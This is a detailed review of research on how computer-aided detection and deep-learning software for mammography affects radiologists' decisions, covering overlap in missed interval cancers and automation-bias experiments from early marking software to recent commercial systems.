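Choosing 1% of examinations at random would catch 1% of the interval cancers, so the software's score carries information that the readers did not use. But a programme that acts only on the highest scores will prevent few interval cancers. At a threshold that would recall 1% of women, the Swedish estimate falls from 19.3% to 4.7%.

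A mark in the wrong place is of little use to a reader and may draw attention away from the cancer. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) examined the software's marks for 46 interval cancers after tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin image slices. The software marked the right spot in 16 cases and only a wrong one in 11. It did worse in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026), which covers women with earlier breast surgery or metal clips from a biopsy. Of their 18 interval cancers, the software located three, marked a different region in seven and gave the rest a low score. A study that looks only at the score for the whole examination can count a mark in the wrong place as a success.

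A software flag would not have helped all of these women, because radiologists had already noticed some of the cancers. Of the 147 interval cancers in the top 1% of Norwegian scores, one or both radiologists had flagged 51. The programme recalled 21 of those women and found no cancer, and decided after discussion not to recall the other 30. Software might have changed some of those 30 decisions.

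The settings in the table do not transfer reliably between clinics either. Kelly and colleagues ran their software silently at two London services in late 2023, with thresholds based on images from about 2016. The software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. They had to reset the thresholds after about two weeks.

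### Why the overlap may be larger or smaller than it looks

A cancer is recorded at screening only if someone recalled the woman. If a study counts only those cancers, human readers as a group cannot have missed any, so the software cannot do better than they did. Complete follow-up corrects this. *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes British data in which the software's sensitivity ranged from 1.4% lower to 0.8% higher than the first reader's when many interval cancers were missing from the records. For a period with more complete records, the software's sensitivity was 2.5% to 7.6% higher.

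In their Norwegian study, Hovda and colleagues counted interval cancers for two years, but they recorded the software's flag as a false alarm if people found the cancer only at the next screen. In the English data, which linked the two screens, the software had flagged 25.1% of the 789 cancers found at the next round. The Norwegian count therefore probably misses many cancers that only the software had flagged.

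Tumours that nobody could have seen increase the measured overlap, because they count as misses for both software and radiologists even though neither made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) found no abnormality on 69% of the earlier screens of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The share in the tomosynthesis study was 41%.

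The estimated overlap depends heavily on which of those two percentages is used. If 41% of the Norwegian interval cancers, about 743, were invisible at screening and the software flagged none of them, then the software and the radiologists both missed 5.4% of all the other cancers. That is still three times the 1.7% expected if their errors were unrelated. At the Swiss share of 69%, about 1,250 cancers would have been invisible. The software left only 1,120 unflagged, so it and the radiologists may not have missed any of the same visible cancers.

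Cancers that people found avoid this problem, since somebody must have seen each one. The Norwegian software placed 107 of them among the 70% of examinations it scored as least suspicious. For 40 of these, one radiologist had seen nothing and the other had rated the finding probably benign. In an earlier Norwegian study, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023), 69 such cancers received less than the software's highest score, and 21 of these had been picked out by only one of the two readers. Many of the cancers the software missed were evidently close calls for people too. But both radiologists had at least an intermediate suspicion of cancer in 12 of the 107, and Hovda and colleagues think the software should most likely have given those 12 a higher score. Human readers are valuable for catching errors of that kind.

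### Human labels and different image detail

Training could also make the software itself miss more of the cancers that people miss, whereas gaps in the records used for testing only distort the count of shared misses. In the DREAM challenge, an examination counted as positive if a biopsy confirmed cancer within a year. Women without symptoms mostly have a biopsy because a reader recalled them. If the reader missed a cancer and it was found 18 months later, its image was labelled normal in the training data. Some of the most successful teams also trained their networks on outside images in which the location of each lesion was marked. Longer follow-up would correct many of the incorrect normal labels, but none of these studies measured how much the labels contributed to the overlap.

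Networks examine images differently from people, however. ecancer's *Radiologists, AI systems show differences in breast-cancer screenings, new case study finds* (2022) describes work by Taro Makino, Krzysztof Geras and others at New York University on soft-tissue lesions, which include masses. Radiologists relied mainly on brightness and shape. The networks used tiny details scattered across the image, mostly outside the regions that radiologists considered important. This difference may explain how software finds some cancers that people overlook, although two readers can use different clues and still miss the same faint tumour.

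Geras argues that researchers must understand and correct the difference before anyone trusts such systems with life-critical decisions. There is good reason to understand it, because a detail that happens to accompany cancer in one hospital's images may be unrelated to it in another's. But if networks were corrected to rely on brightness and shape, as radiologists do, they would be easier to trust but would probably also miss more of the cancers that radiologists miss.

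## Experiments with early marking software that missed cancers

Stored mammograms can show which cancers are hard for both people and software to detect, but not how readers respond when the software gets one wrong. To study those responses, researchers have to show readers the software's output, including its mistakes, and compare their decisions with decisions about the same images without it. Several groups tried this with marking software between 1998 and 2008.

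### No effect on average

The British trial of the R2 ImageChecker, reported in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005), tested whether a less qualified reader using the software's marks could replace a radiologist as second reader. The worked example with 60 cancers comes from this trial. Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians from five English centres each read 180 examinations twice, at least a week apart and in random order. They had the films and a printed copy of the images both times, but the printed copy showed the software's marks only once.

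With the marks, the share of cancers that readers missed fell by only half a percentage point, and the share of healthy women they recalled was 18.2%, compared with 18.3% without them. Taylor and colleagues then ran a second experiment that favoured the software. All 44 cancers in it had previously been missed by a reader, and the researchers gave preference to those the software had marked when selecting them. Even so, the sensitivity of the 35 readers rose only from 78% to 81%, and the confidence interval for the gain just included zero.

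An average near zero could mean that readers ignored the marks. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, checked this by comparing each reader's two decisions about the same woman. For women with cancer, the decision changed in 422 of 2,988 pairs. It changed for the better 220 times and for the worse 202 times. Some of this is noise, because experts who read the same film twice often disagree with themselves. But the direction of the changes depended on the software:

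| Change in decision when the reader had the marks | For the better | For the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software marked | 147 | 113 |
| Cancers the software missed | 73 | 89 |

A difference this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time if all the decisions were independent. They weren't, since they concerned only 60 cancers, and the software had missed only 15 of those. The evidence is therefore weaker than the same number of independent decisions would provide.

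The results were clearer for normal examinations. When the software left a normal examination unmarked, readers recalled 9.7% of the women, compared with 15.5% when the same readers saw the same films without software. When it put false marks on a normal examination, the recall rate hardly changed (20.0% with marks and 18.9% without). The absence of marks apparently reassured readers. This is good for healthy women, although the software was not designed for that purpose. It would be bad for a woman whose cancer the software had left unmarked, but the trial could not test this because each of its three sets of 60 examinations contained only one or two cancers with no marks at all.

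### Twenty readers with marks and nineteen without

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled a new set with many more cancers that the software had missed for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. The set had 60 examinations, 30 with cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those cancers. It had left nine of the 20 without any mark and put marks only in the wrong places on the other 11. The software's manufacturer supplied the images and ran them through the same version used in the trial.

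The researchers wanted readers to behave as they had in the trial, so they did not disclose that the software now missed two cancers in three instead of about one in three. They also disguised the change by keeping the number of examinations the same and the number of correctly marked cancers close to what readers had seen before. Twenty readers from the trial read the set once, with the software's marks.

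The study was meant only to estimate how often people fail when the software has failed, which is an input to the probability models. But the readers did far worse than expected. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% in the trial. At least 18 of the 20 readers missed seven of the nine unmarked cancers, and all 20 missed two of them.

Either the software had misled the readers or the cancers were unusually hard to detect. Alberdi and colleagues tested this by having 19 other readers examine the same films without the software. These readers recalled 68% of the women with cancer, so the cancers were harder to detect than usual, but the readers who had used the software had still done much worse.

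Six senior members of the second group then looked at the cancers again, this time knowing where they were. Based on their comments, the researchers decided that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram and repeated the analysis without them. Four of these cancers had no marks, and the other two had marks in the wrong places.

| Share of women with cancer whom readers recalled | All 30 cancers, with marks | All 30 cancers, without marks | 24 visible cancers, with marks | 24 visible cancers, without marks |
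|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software made no mark | 21% | 46% | 33% | 54% |
| Software marked only wrong places | 53% | 66% | 55% | 67% |
| Software marked the cancer | 81% | 90% | 81% | 90% |

Readers with the software did worse in every row. The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant with or without the six doubtful cancers, but the difference in the last row is not.

"Probably invisible" may be too strong a description of those six cancers. Readers without marks recalled only 14% of healthy women, but the percentages imply that they recalled these six women more than 40% of the time. The images must have contained some trace of the cancers or something else that looked suspicious. Since both groups read the same films, the comparison would be fair with the six included, but leaving them out is the cautious choice because it makes the gap smaller.

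### How much of the gap comes from the missing marks

Both groups read the same films, so harder images cannot explain the difference, but differences between the readers might. The researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers who had the software's marks were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 who did not. The paperwork also differed, with a printed copy of each mammogram for readers with marks and an outline diagram of the breasts for the others.

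Correct marks should help readers, yet readers with marks recalled nine percentage points fewer of the women whose cancers were correctly marked. If those nine points reflect a general difference between the two groups, they should be subtracted from the other gaps as well. The gap for cancers with no marks then shrinks from 25 points to 16, and the gap for wrongly marked cancers from 13 points to 4. Without the six doubtful cancers, the adjusted gaps are 12 and 3 points. By this estimate, more than half of the gap for cancers with no marks remains, but very little of the gap for wrongly marked ones.

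Even that may be generous, because the readers with marks also recalled fewer healthy women: 6% instead of 12% when the examination had no marks, and 8% instead of 13% when it had false marks. They seem to have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Such reluctance lowers recall by different numbers of percentage points in different groups, because it changes decisions about borderline images far more than decisions about obvious ones. Odds (the number of women recalled for each one not recalled) allow for this better than percentages do. The odds of recall without the software were 2.1 times the odds with it for correctly marked cancers, 2.4 times for visible cancers with no marks, and between 1.7 and 2.1 times for wrongly marked cancers and both kinds of normal examination. A uniform reluctance would produce nearly the same pattern. The unmarked cancers stand out, with a ratio of 3.2, only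 when the six doubtful cancers are put back in.

The software may still have done harm, because it might have caused the readers' reluctance. It left 27 examinations in this set unmarked, compared with somewhere between 7 and 13 in each set of the trial, and a long run of unmarked examinations may have inclined readers to pass everything. If so, the subtraction removes part of the software's real effect. The experiment cannot show whether this happened. The software probably accounts for some of the 25-point difference, but the full figure should not be quoted as the size of automation bias.

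In the original trial, the same readers read with and without marks, which makes the comparison fairer than one between different groups of readers. With the software's output, they missed only 2.3 percentage points more of the cancers it had missed. But most of those cancers were on images with marks elsewhere, and readers should be most reassured when an image has no marks at all. The two results are therefore compatible, and the true effect on unmarked cancers probably lies between them.

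It also matters that the readers did not know how often the software missed cancers. Ten of the 20 readers filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found the marks more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones. The readers still trusted the software as they had learned to in the trial, although it had become much worse.

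The experiment is a poor guide to how often readers go wrong in practice, because nine of its 27 examinations without marks contained cancer. In ordinary screening, on the manufacturer's figures, fewer than 2 in 1,000 would. Relaxing when the software marks nothing is therefore a reasonable bet in a clinic, but it was a bad one in this set. Still, when a cancer has no mark, the reader in either setting has good reason to trust the software and no warning that it has failed. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that readers behave differently when half the women have cancer, but note that both groups of readers read the same set, so the high number of cancers is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

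### Did the best readers lose the most?

Povyakalo and colleagues also used the original trial to test whether the marks helped some readers and hurt others. They scored each of the 50 readers on how well they told cancers from normal examinations without marks. The score is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a reader who guesses gets 0 and a perfect reader gets 1. The readers' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers then fitted two regression models, one to the readings with marks and one to the readings without, to predict the chance of recall from the reader's score and the difficulty of the cancer. A difference between the two predictions suggested that the marks had helped or hurt.

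The differences suggested dividing the readers at a score of 0.65, with six above and 44 below, and dividing the cancers into the 15 difficult and 45 easier ones used in the worked example. For the 44 readers, the marks raised sensitivity on the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six best readers, they lowered sensitivity on the difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). This amounts to about 32 more correct recalls in the first group and 13 fewer in the second, a net gain of about 19, close to the 18 found across the whole trial.

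If this is right, marking software helps weaker readers find cancers they would usually find anyway, but causes a programme to miss some of the cancers that only its best readers can find. The analysis was exploratory, however. The researchers chose both dividing lines after seeing where the effects lay, and did not adjust the confidence intervals for this.

Luck may also explain part of the six best readers' decline with the marks. They were chosen because they scored well without the marks, and people selected for a high score tend to do a little worse the next time. Without marks, these six recalled 40% of the women with difficult cancers, and the other readers recalled 29%. With marks, the six recalled about 26%. If their whole advantage had been luck, they would have fallen to around 29% anyway. Some of it was surely skill, so luck cannot account for the whole drop, but it could account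 for a good part of it. Povyakalo and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter, because readers' scores did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity without marks. This is weak evidence, because the correlation only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08) and sensitivity is one of the two components of the score. The original trial report had found no evidence that the marks affected able and less able readers differently.

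The analysis also doesn't link the loss to missing marks. When the researchers looked only at cancers the software had missed, they found no significant effect on the best readers. The paper's two tables also give different counts of the cancers the software marked (45 and 41). This discrepancy doesn't affect the 1.6- and 14.5-point figures, because the groups used to calculate them were based only on difficulty, but it does affect any breakdown by correct and incorrect marks.

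### Recalling the right woman for the wrong spot

All these figures count a recall as correct if the woman has cancer, even if the reader was worried about a different part of the breast. In 2008, Alberdi and others went back to the trial's paper forms to see which spots the readers had circled. The forms covered 5,839 readings of 59 cancers. In 13.5% of the recalls, the reader had not identified the cancer as suspicious, and this share was about the same with and without the software. These women may still get the right diagnosis, but the follow-up tests could concentrate on healthy tissue and miss the tumour.

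The forms also allowed a closer test of how the prompts influenced readers, since each reader had judged the same lesion with and without the software. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues report that readers were more likely to examine a cancer if the software had marked it, as its designers intended, and also more likely to judge it malignant. If the software had not marked a cancer, readers were less likely to notice it or consider it malignant than when they had no software. These effects cancelled out on average. False marks made healthy tissue look more suspicious, and this effect was stronger than that of correct marks on cancers.

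The researchers consider it an unintended effect when a mark changes how suspicious a spot looks, because the software was supposed only to point to the spot. According to AuntMinnieEurope, a radiologist who heard Alberdi present the study disagreed, saying, "That is exactly what CAD is for." The objection has some force, because if a mark is evidence of cancer, a reader who gives it no weight throws information away. But then a missing mark is evidence against cancer, so a reader who gives weight to the marks will be misled whenever the software misses a cancer.

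In the results from the forms, the most effective 10 to 20% of readers missed more cancers of moderate difficulty when the software had marked them correctly. It is hard to see why a correct mark would make a good reader overlook a cancer. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a correct mark may lose its value when obviously false ones surround it. But top scorers tend to score lower on a second reading, which would explain the result at least as well and adds to the doubt about the 14.5-point drop.

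### Experiments that changed the marks

The best way to isolate the effect of the marks is to change them while keeping the readers and images the same. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, Zheng (2001) had seven radiologists read 120 cases under five conditions. One condition had no marks. In the other four, the software marked either 90% or 50% of the lesions and made an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

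The most accurate marks improved the radiologists' performance, and performance declined as the marks got worse. With fewer correct marks and more false ones, the radiologists also missed more of the unmarked lesions. All seven showed the same trends. Because the experimenters controlled the marks, differences between groups of readers can't explain these results, so the experiment is better evidence that prompts influence readers than the comparison of 20 readers with 19. However, the worst condition was harsher than any system on sale. It had two false marks per image, or about eight per ordinary four-image examination, while the ImageChecker averaged about two per examination. A 2004 paper by the same group also supports the experiment's findings.

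In an American experiment that Taplin and others published in 2006, 19 radiologists each read 341 mammograms with and without software. As in Britain, the software had opposite effects. Radiologists were more likely to act on a visible cancer if the software had marked it, and less likely to act on a visible mass that it had not marked. Patient Care Online's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* quotes Taplin's view that the radiologists "may have been deferring" to the software. Because the same radiologists read with and without it, the experiment supports the British finding without the weakness of comparing separate groups.

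Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) disagree. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, they conclude that the absence of a correct mark did not mislead the readers. They studied eight readers who used a later version of the ImageChecker on about 10,000 old screening examinations, among which cancers were rare, as they are in practice. The software had failed to mark the right spot for 193 women with cancer, and the readers recalled 29 of them.

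The 29 recalls show that readers could overrule the software. Little can be concluded about the other 164 women, because many of their cancers came to light only years later and may have been invisible at the time, and nobody in the analysis read the same films without marks. A breakdown of the published counts resembles the earlier British results. Readers recalled 8 of 108 women whose examinations had no marks (7%) and 21 of 85 whose examinations had marks only in the wrong places (25%). Images in which the software finds nothing tend to look harmless to people too. Alberdi's readers without software also did worse on the examinations that the software had left blank, so the absence of marks may not explain the lower figure.

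*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reported the most favourable result for software that misses many cancers. Nineteen radiologists read 120 examinations, 31 of which came from women later diagnosed with an interval cancer. The software marked only 16 of the 31. Sensitivity still rose from 32.2% to 42.1% when the radiologists used it, but recalls of women without cancer also rose substantially, from 16.9% to 23.9%, and all 19 radiologists recalled more women.

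The number of examinations the software left unmarked may explain why these radiologists became more willing to recall patients and Alberdi's readers less willing. The software in this experiment marked 82% of the normal examinations, so readers were usually shown something suspicious and seldom had an unmarked examination to reassure them. In Alberdi's set, 60% of the normal examinations were unmarked. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways, but it suggests that a threshold setting that produces annoying false marks may also protect against false reassurance.

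### What readers did with the marks

Researchers cannot tell from a reader's decisions alone why the reader passed over a cancer. Researchers in Edinburgh had begun watching and interviewing readers before the ImageChecker went on sale. In *Prompting in practice*, Hartswood, Procter and Williams (1998) studied five radiologists at a Scottish screening centre who used PROMAM, a local prototype. The training stressed that a mark was only a reason to look at a place, and that readers should base their decision on the film.

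The radiologists did not keep to this. After 11 of 16 sessions with marks, they said the marks had affected at least one recall decision. Sometimes a mark had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. In other cases they had already seen a spot but could not decide about it, so they relied on the software. One radiologist found the absence of a mark reassuring, but added that it might be "falsely reassuring sometimes".

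The same experiment produced some revealing counts. One radiologist read each of 2,002 old examinations with marks and another read it without. In 165 cases only one of the two recalled the woman:

| Recalled by only one of the two readers | Software had marked the suspicious feature | Software had not marked it |
|---|---|---|
| Reader with marks | 35 | 34 |
| Reader without marks | 31 | 65 |

Hartswood and colleagues take this as evidence that the marks influenced decisions, since readers who saw them agreed with the software more often. In the table, readers with marks made barely more recalls for features the software had marked than readers without them, but only about half as many for features it had not marked. The absence of a mark therefore seems to have influenced readers more than its presence. The counts include healthy women, so many of the avoided recalls would probably have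 been unnecessary. The counts may not be fully comparable, because readers with marks recorded for themselves whether a mark was correct, while the researchers and a radiologist worked this out afterwards for the other readers.

Readers also learned that the software often marked the edge of the film or calcium in blood vessels, and to save effort they began to dismiss marks in those places from the printed sheet alone. One radiologist said it "would be awful if there was a lesion there one day". Such habits may explain how readers can miss a cancer that the software has correctly marked.

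Later observers saw the same behaviour with the ImageChecker. Alberdi and colleagues describe about a month of watching and filming readers as they thought aloud, both in the trial and in everyday screening. One reader, looking at a dense breast, said she would probably have let it go without the mark, but with it she would probably recall the woman. Others treated a missing mark as a reason not to recall. Over time, readers formed expectations about what the software would and wouldn't mark, and read each image with those in mind. In a doctoral thesis on PROMAM, *Human Factors in Computer-aided Mammography*, Hartswood (1999) concludes that readers used the marks in whatever way suited the problem at hand, not only for detection.

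### Three explanations

Readers might search less when the sheet is blank, giving the film only a brief look and never seeing the cancer. Psychologists have found that students monitoring simulated aircraft instruments often missed events that their automated aid failed to report, even though they knew that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were completely reliable. Alberdi and colleagues considered a similar effect plausible for mammography but wrote in 2005 that they had found no evidence of it in the trial or the follow-up studies. Their later analysis of the forms does not settle the matter, because readers might not have circled a spot they saw but dismissed. Eye-tracking, which researchers have since used with deep-learning software, can show whether a reader looked at a particular spot.

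Alternatively, readers might see the cancer but dismiss it. They notice a faint shadow, are not sure what it is, and decide it is harmless because it has no mark. This explanation has the best support, because readers described doing this and observers watched them do it. It also accounts for the drop in false recalls when the same readers saw blank sheets. Many of the women who avoided a false recall presumably had something slightly odd on their films, and the missing mark persuaded readers not to recall them.

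The last possibility is that readers who know marks are coming shift their threshold and let more doubtful spots pass at first, without later changing a decision. None of the experiments could test this directly, but it would explain why readers with marks seemed more reluctant to recall women in general. It explains the shortfall in detecting correctly marked cancers less well, because the mark should have made the reader look at the spot again.

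More than one of these explanations may be true, and the remedies differ. In their chapter, Alberdi and colleagues propose making readers record every feature they are considering before the marks appear. That would keep them searching and make it harder to drop a suspicion quietly when no mark appears. They also propose slipping a few fictitious cases with wrong marks into the daily workload, so that readers remember what a miss looks like. Flight simulators similarly give pilots more mechanical failures than they would meet in the air. They doubt that telling readers to ignore missing marks would work, since readers may not know they are relying on them, and a missing mark carries some information. A better rule might tell readers how much weight to give it. A shifted threshold would be the hardest to correct, because it affects even the first opinion a reader writes down.

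## Experiments with deep-learning software that gives wrong advice

Early marking software made so many false marks that readers had reason to be sceptical of it. Deep-learning software is right much more often, so readers have more reason to believe it and see fewer of its mistakes. Its prompts could therefore influence readers more, even as misses become rarer.

### Planted errors

The most dramatic results come from an experiment with no real software in it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A suggested category accompanied each mammogram, and the radiologists believed that it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of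 how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists put in the right category:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The gap probably overstates the harm, because the radiologists always had a suggestion, so the comparison combines the benefit of good advice with the damage from bad advice. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. For example, if a reader calls a normal breast benign, the woman isn't recalled under either category.

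Trainees seem especially easy to mislead. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was correct and in 67.3% when the researchers had deliberately made it wrong. Most of the difference came from residents early in their training.

### Cancers that a commercial system missed

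Planted errors differ from the mistakes that software really makes. Cancers that good software misses often look harmless, so a reader viewing the image has little reason to disagree with the software. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) therefore used real mistakes made by a commercial system from Lunit.

Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without software and the same 60 with it six weeks later. The software put a prompt on every region that it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers had deliberately included many examinations on which the software made errors. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false prompts on 14 of the 20 examinations without cancer.

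On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, so a typical reader recalled five or six of these women instead of ten. The same readers saw the same images both times, so differences in the images or the group of readers cannot explain the drop. This design avoids the main weakness of the 2004 experiment with early marking software.

Oddly, the readers recalled fewer women without cancer when the software gave false prompts. Median specificity on these 14 examinations rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false suspicion when reading alone, but only two did so when the screen showed three false prompts. Those prompts had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and such low scores may have reassured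 readers who were already worried about a spot.

The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. The odds of recall fell by a factor of about 2.4 for the healthy women with false prompts and about 3.9 for the women with missed cancers. These figures are rough because they come from medians, but they suggest that a general reluctance to recall could explain much of the drop in sensitivity, though probably not all of it.

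*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports the same combination in a Swedish experiment, where software reduced radiologists' sensitivity by 7% and raised their specificity by 28%. They took 13 seconds per examination with the software and 21 without it. The test set had a far higher proportion of cancers than real screening. Without the software, the radiologists caught many more cancers than the original screening readers had, but also raised many more false alarms. Readers who expect a test to contain many cancers recall women more readily, and the software seems to have made them more cautious again. Part of the drop that Taib and colleagues measured may likewise have come from software reducing this extra readiness to recall, which readers in a clinic would not have had.

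### What the readers' eyes did

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes to see whether they had searched less. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one place) per second with the software and 0.47 without it. Over a 30-second reading, that is about 13 pauses instead of 14. The pauses were also slightly shorter with the software, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The abstract reports the shorter pauses for the examinations with false prompts, while AuntMinnie reports them for the missed cancers.

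Both differences are statistically significant but tiny. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the software failed to highlight the right area, and so left lesions undetected. One fewer pause seems unlikely to have made a typical reader miss four or five more cancers out of 14. It could have if the lost pause was usually the one on the tumour, but an average over the whole reading cannot show that. Of the three explanations the early experiments left open, seeing the cancer and dismissing it fits these figures better than failing to look.

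The eye-tracking is more useful for checking whether the order of the sessions affected the results. Everyone read without software first, so boredom or familiarity with the images might have changed how they read the second time. But according to Hall, the readers' gaze changed only on examinations where the software was wrong. If they had been tired of the images, it should have changed on the other examinations too.

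The experiment had only ten readers, 14 missed cancers and one company's software, and the readers had little previous experience of using AI. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 examinations, which no clinic would tolerate. The readers could find most of the missed cancers unaided, whereas in the Norwegian and English screening records described earlier, people had found only 28% and 8% of the cancers that software left unflagged. Because the test set was rich in the cancers for which a human check is most valuable, it is a good test of whether readers still find them when the software is wrong, but it gives little indication of how often a screening programme would lose such a cancer.

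Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers concentrate on reducing misses, because readers seem able to dismiss false prompts. They also advise against adding prompts, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. The two recommendations conflict unless the software improves, because the simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to lower the threshold and show more prompts. The prompts may not account for all of the extra time, as images that attract many prompts are probably more complicated to read.

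### An experiment in which software helped

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues reported a more favorable result in 2025, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. Twelve Dutch radiologists read 150 screening mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without the commercial program Transpara. When a radiologist opened an examination, Transpara immediately showed its overall risk category, and a click then showed marks and scores for suspicious regions.

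The radiologists were better at telling examinations with cancer from those without when they used the software. Their average area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen examination with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant.

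With the software, the radiologists also spent longer looking at the area around a cancer (5.4 seconds, compared with 4.4 without it), and their fixations covered less of the breast (9.5%, compared with 11.1%). They did not look at the cancer any sooner. Gommers (2026), whose doctoral thesis *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* includes this experiment, suggests that radiologists began with their usual search and turned to the software's regions only after clicking to display its marks.

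A narrower search is efficient if the software is right, and on these images it nearly always was. By itself it had an AUC of 0.99, which is better than the radiologists managed even with its help. It rated none of the 75 cancers as low risk:

| Software's rating | Cancers | Recalled without software | Recalled with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 59 | 89.5% | 95.6% |
| Medium-high | 12 | 54.9% | 61.8% |
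| Intermediate | 4 | 46% | 40% |
| Low | 0 | – | – |

The experiment therefore could not show what happens when software gives a cancer its lowest rating. The third row gives a hint, but it covers only four cancers, for which correct recalls fell from 22 to 19. One ill-defined mass accounts for the whole decrease. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled the woman with this mass when reading alone, but only four did after the software rated her risk as intermediate.

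Gommers also sorted the missed cancers by how long the radiologist had looked at them. The software reduced the number of misses from 165 to 115. The percentages in the thesis imply that misses in which the radiologist never looked at the cancer fell from about 21 to 10, and those after a look of up to a second fell from about 50 to 24. But misses after a longer look fell only from about 94 to 81. The differences in the proportions of each type of miss could be due to chance, and almost all the cancers had a high rating. Still, most of the remaining misses were cancers that a radiologist had looked at for more than a second and decided not to act on, and directing the eyes to the right place does not help much with those.

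### How both results can be true

In both experiments, readers did the unaided reading first, so an effect of order alone should probably have pushed the results in the same direction. But sensitivity fell on Taib's missed cancers and tended to rise in the Dutch set, most likely because the British test set had many cases the software got wrong and the Dutch set had almost none.

Gommers tested this in a second experiment in the same thesis. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 examinations with and without software. This time, the set included many examinations chosen because the software had got them wrong, either by scoring a cancer below 43 out of 100 or by scoring an examination without cancer 43 or more.

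| Readers' AUC | Without software | Marks on request | Everything shown at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations the software got right | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| Examinations the software got wrong | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |

The same radiologists performed better than they did unaided when the software was right, and worse when it was wrong. All four differences were statistically significant.

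The "without software" column shows that the cases the software got wrong were also hard for the radiologists. Their AUC of 0.383 was worse than guessing, so they tended to find these healthy women more suspicious than these women with cancer even without the software. The fall to about 0.22 with the software shows that its prompts also influenced them. However, this fall combines missed cancers with false alarms, and most of the separate comparisons of sensitivity and specificity were not statistically significant. Taib's experiment is better evidence about unprompted cancers.

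Whether a programme gains or loses overall depends on how often each kind of case occurs. In the Norwegian records, people found 431 cancers that the software did not flag, and the software flagged 692 that people did not find. If readers who saw the software's output lost about 45% of the 431, the same share that Taib's readers lost of the cancers the software missed, they would lose 194 cancers. They would need to find 28% of the 692 to offset that loss. The Dutch radiologists did better than that in the 2025 experiment, where the software cut their misses among the very high-rated cancers by 58%.

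This arithmetic is rough, since it mixes different programs and countries, and the Norwegian figures come from pairs of readers. Readers in a test may also act on correct prompts more readily than they would in a clinic. But the arithmetic shows that a programme could find more cancers with the software and still send home women whom its readers would have recalled without it.

### Showing less, or showing it later

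If the software's output misleads readers, one remedy is to hide it until they ask for it. Gommers's second experiment tested a mild version of this, in which the radiologists had to click to see the marks. Seven of the nine preferred this to seeing everything at once, but it made no difference to their accuracy, and they did about as badly as before on examinations that the software had got wrong.

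This is not surprising, because the risk category still appeared immediately. In that version of Transpara, "low" means that there are no marks to show. For an unprompted cancer in that category, the radiologist therefore knew that the software had marked nothing before deciding whether to click. The test shows that delaying the marks is not enough, but not whether hiding the category as well would help.

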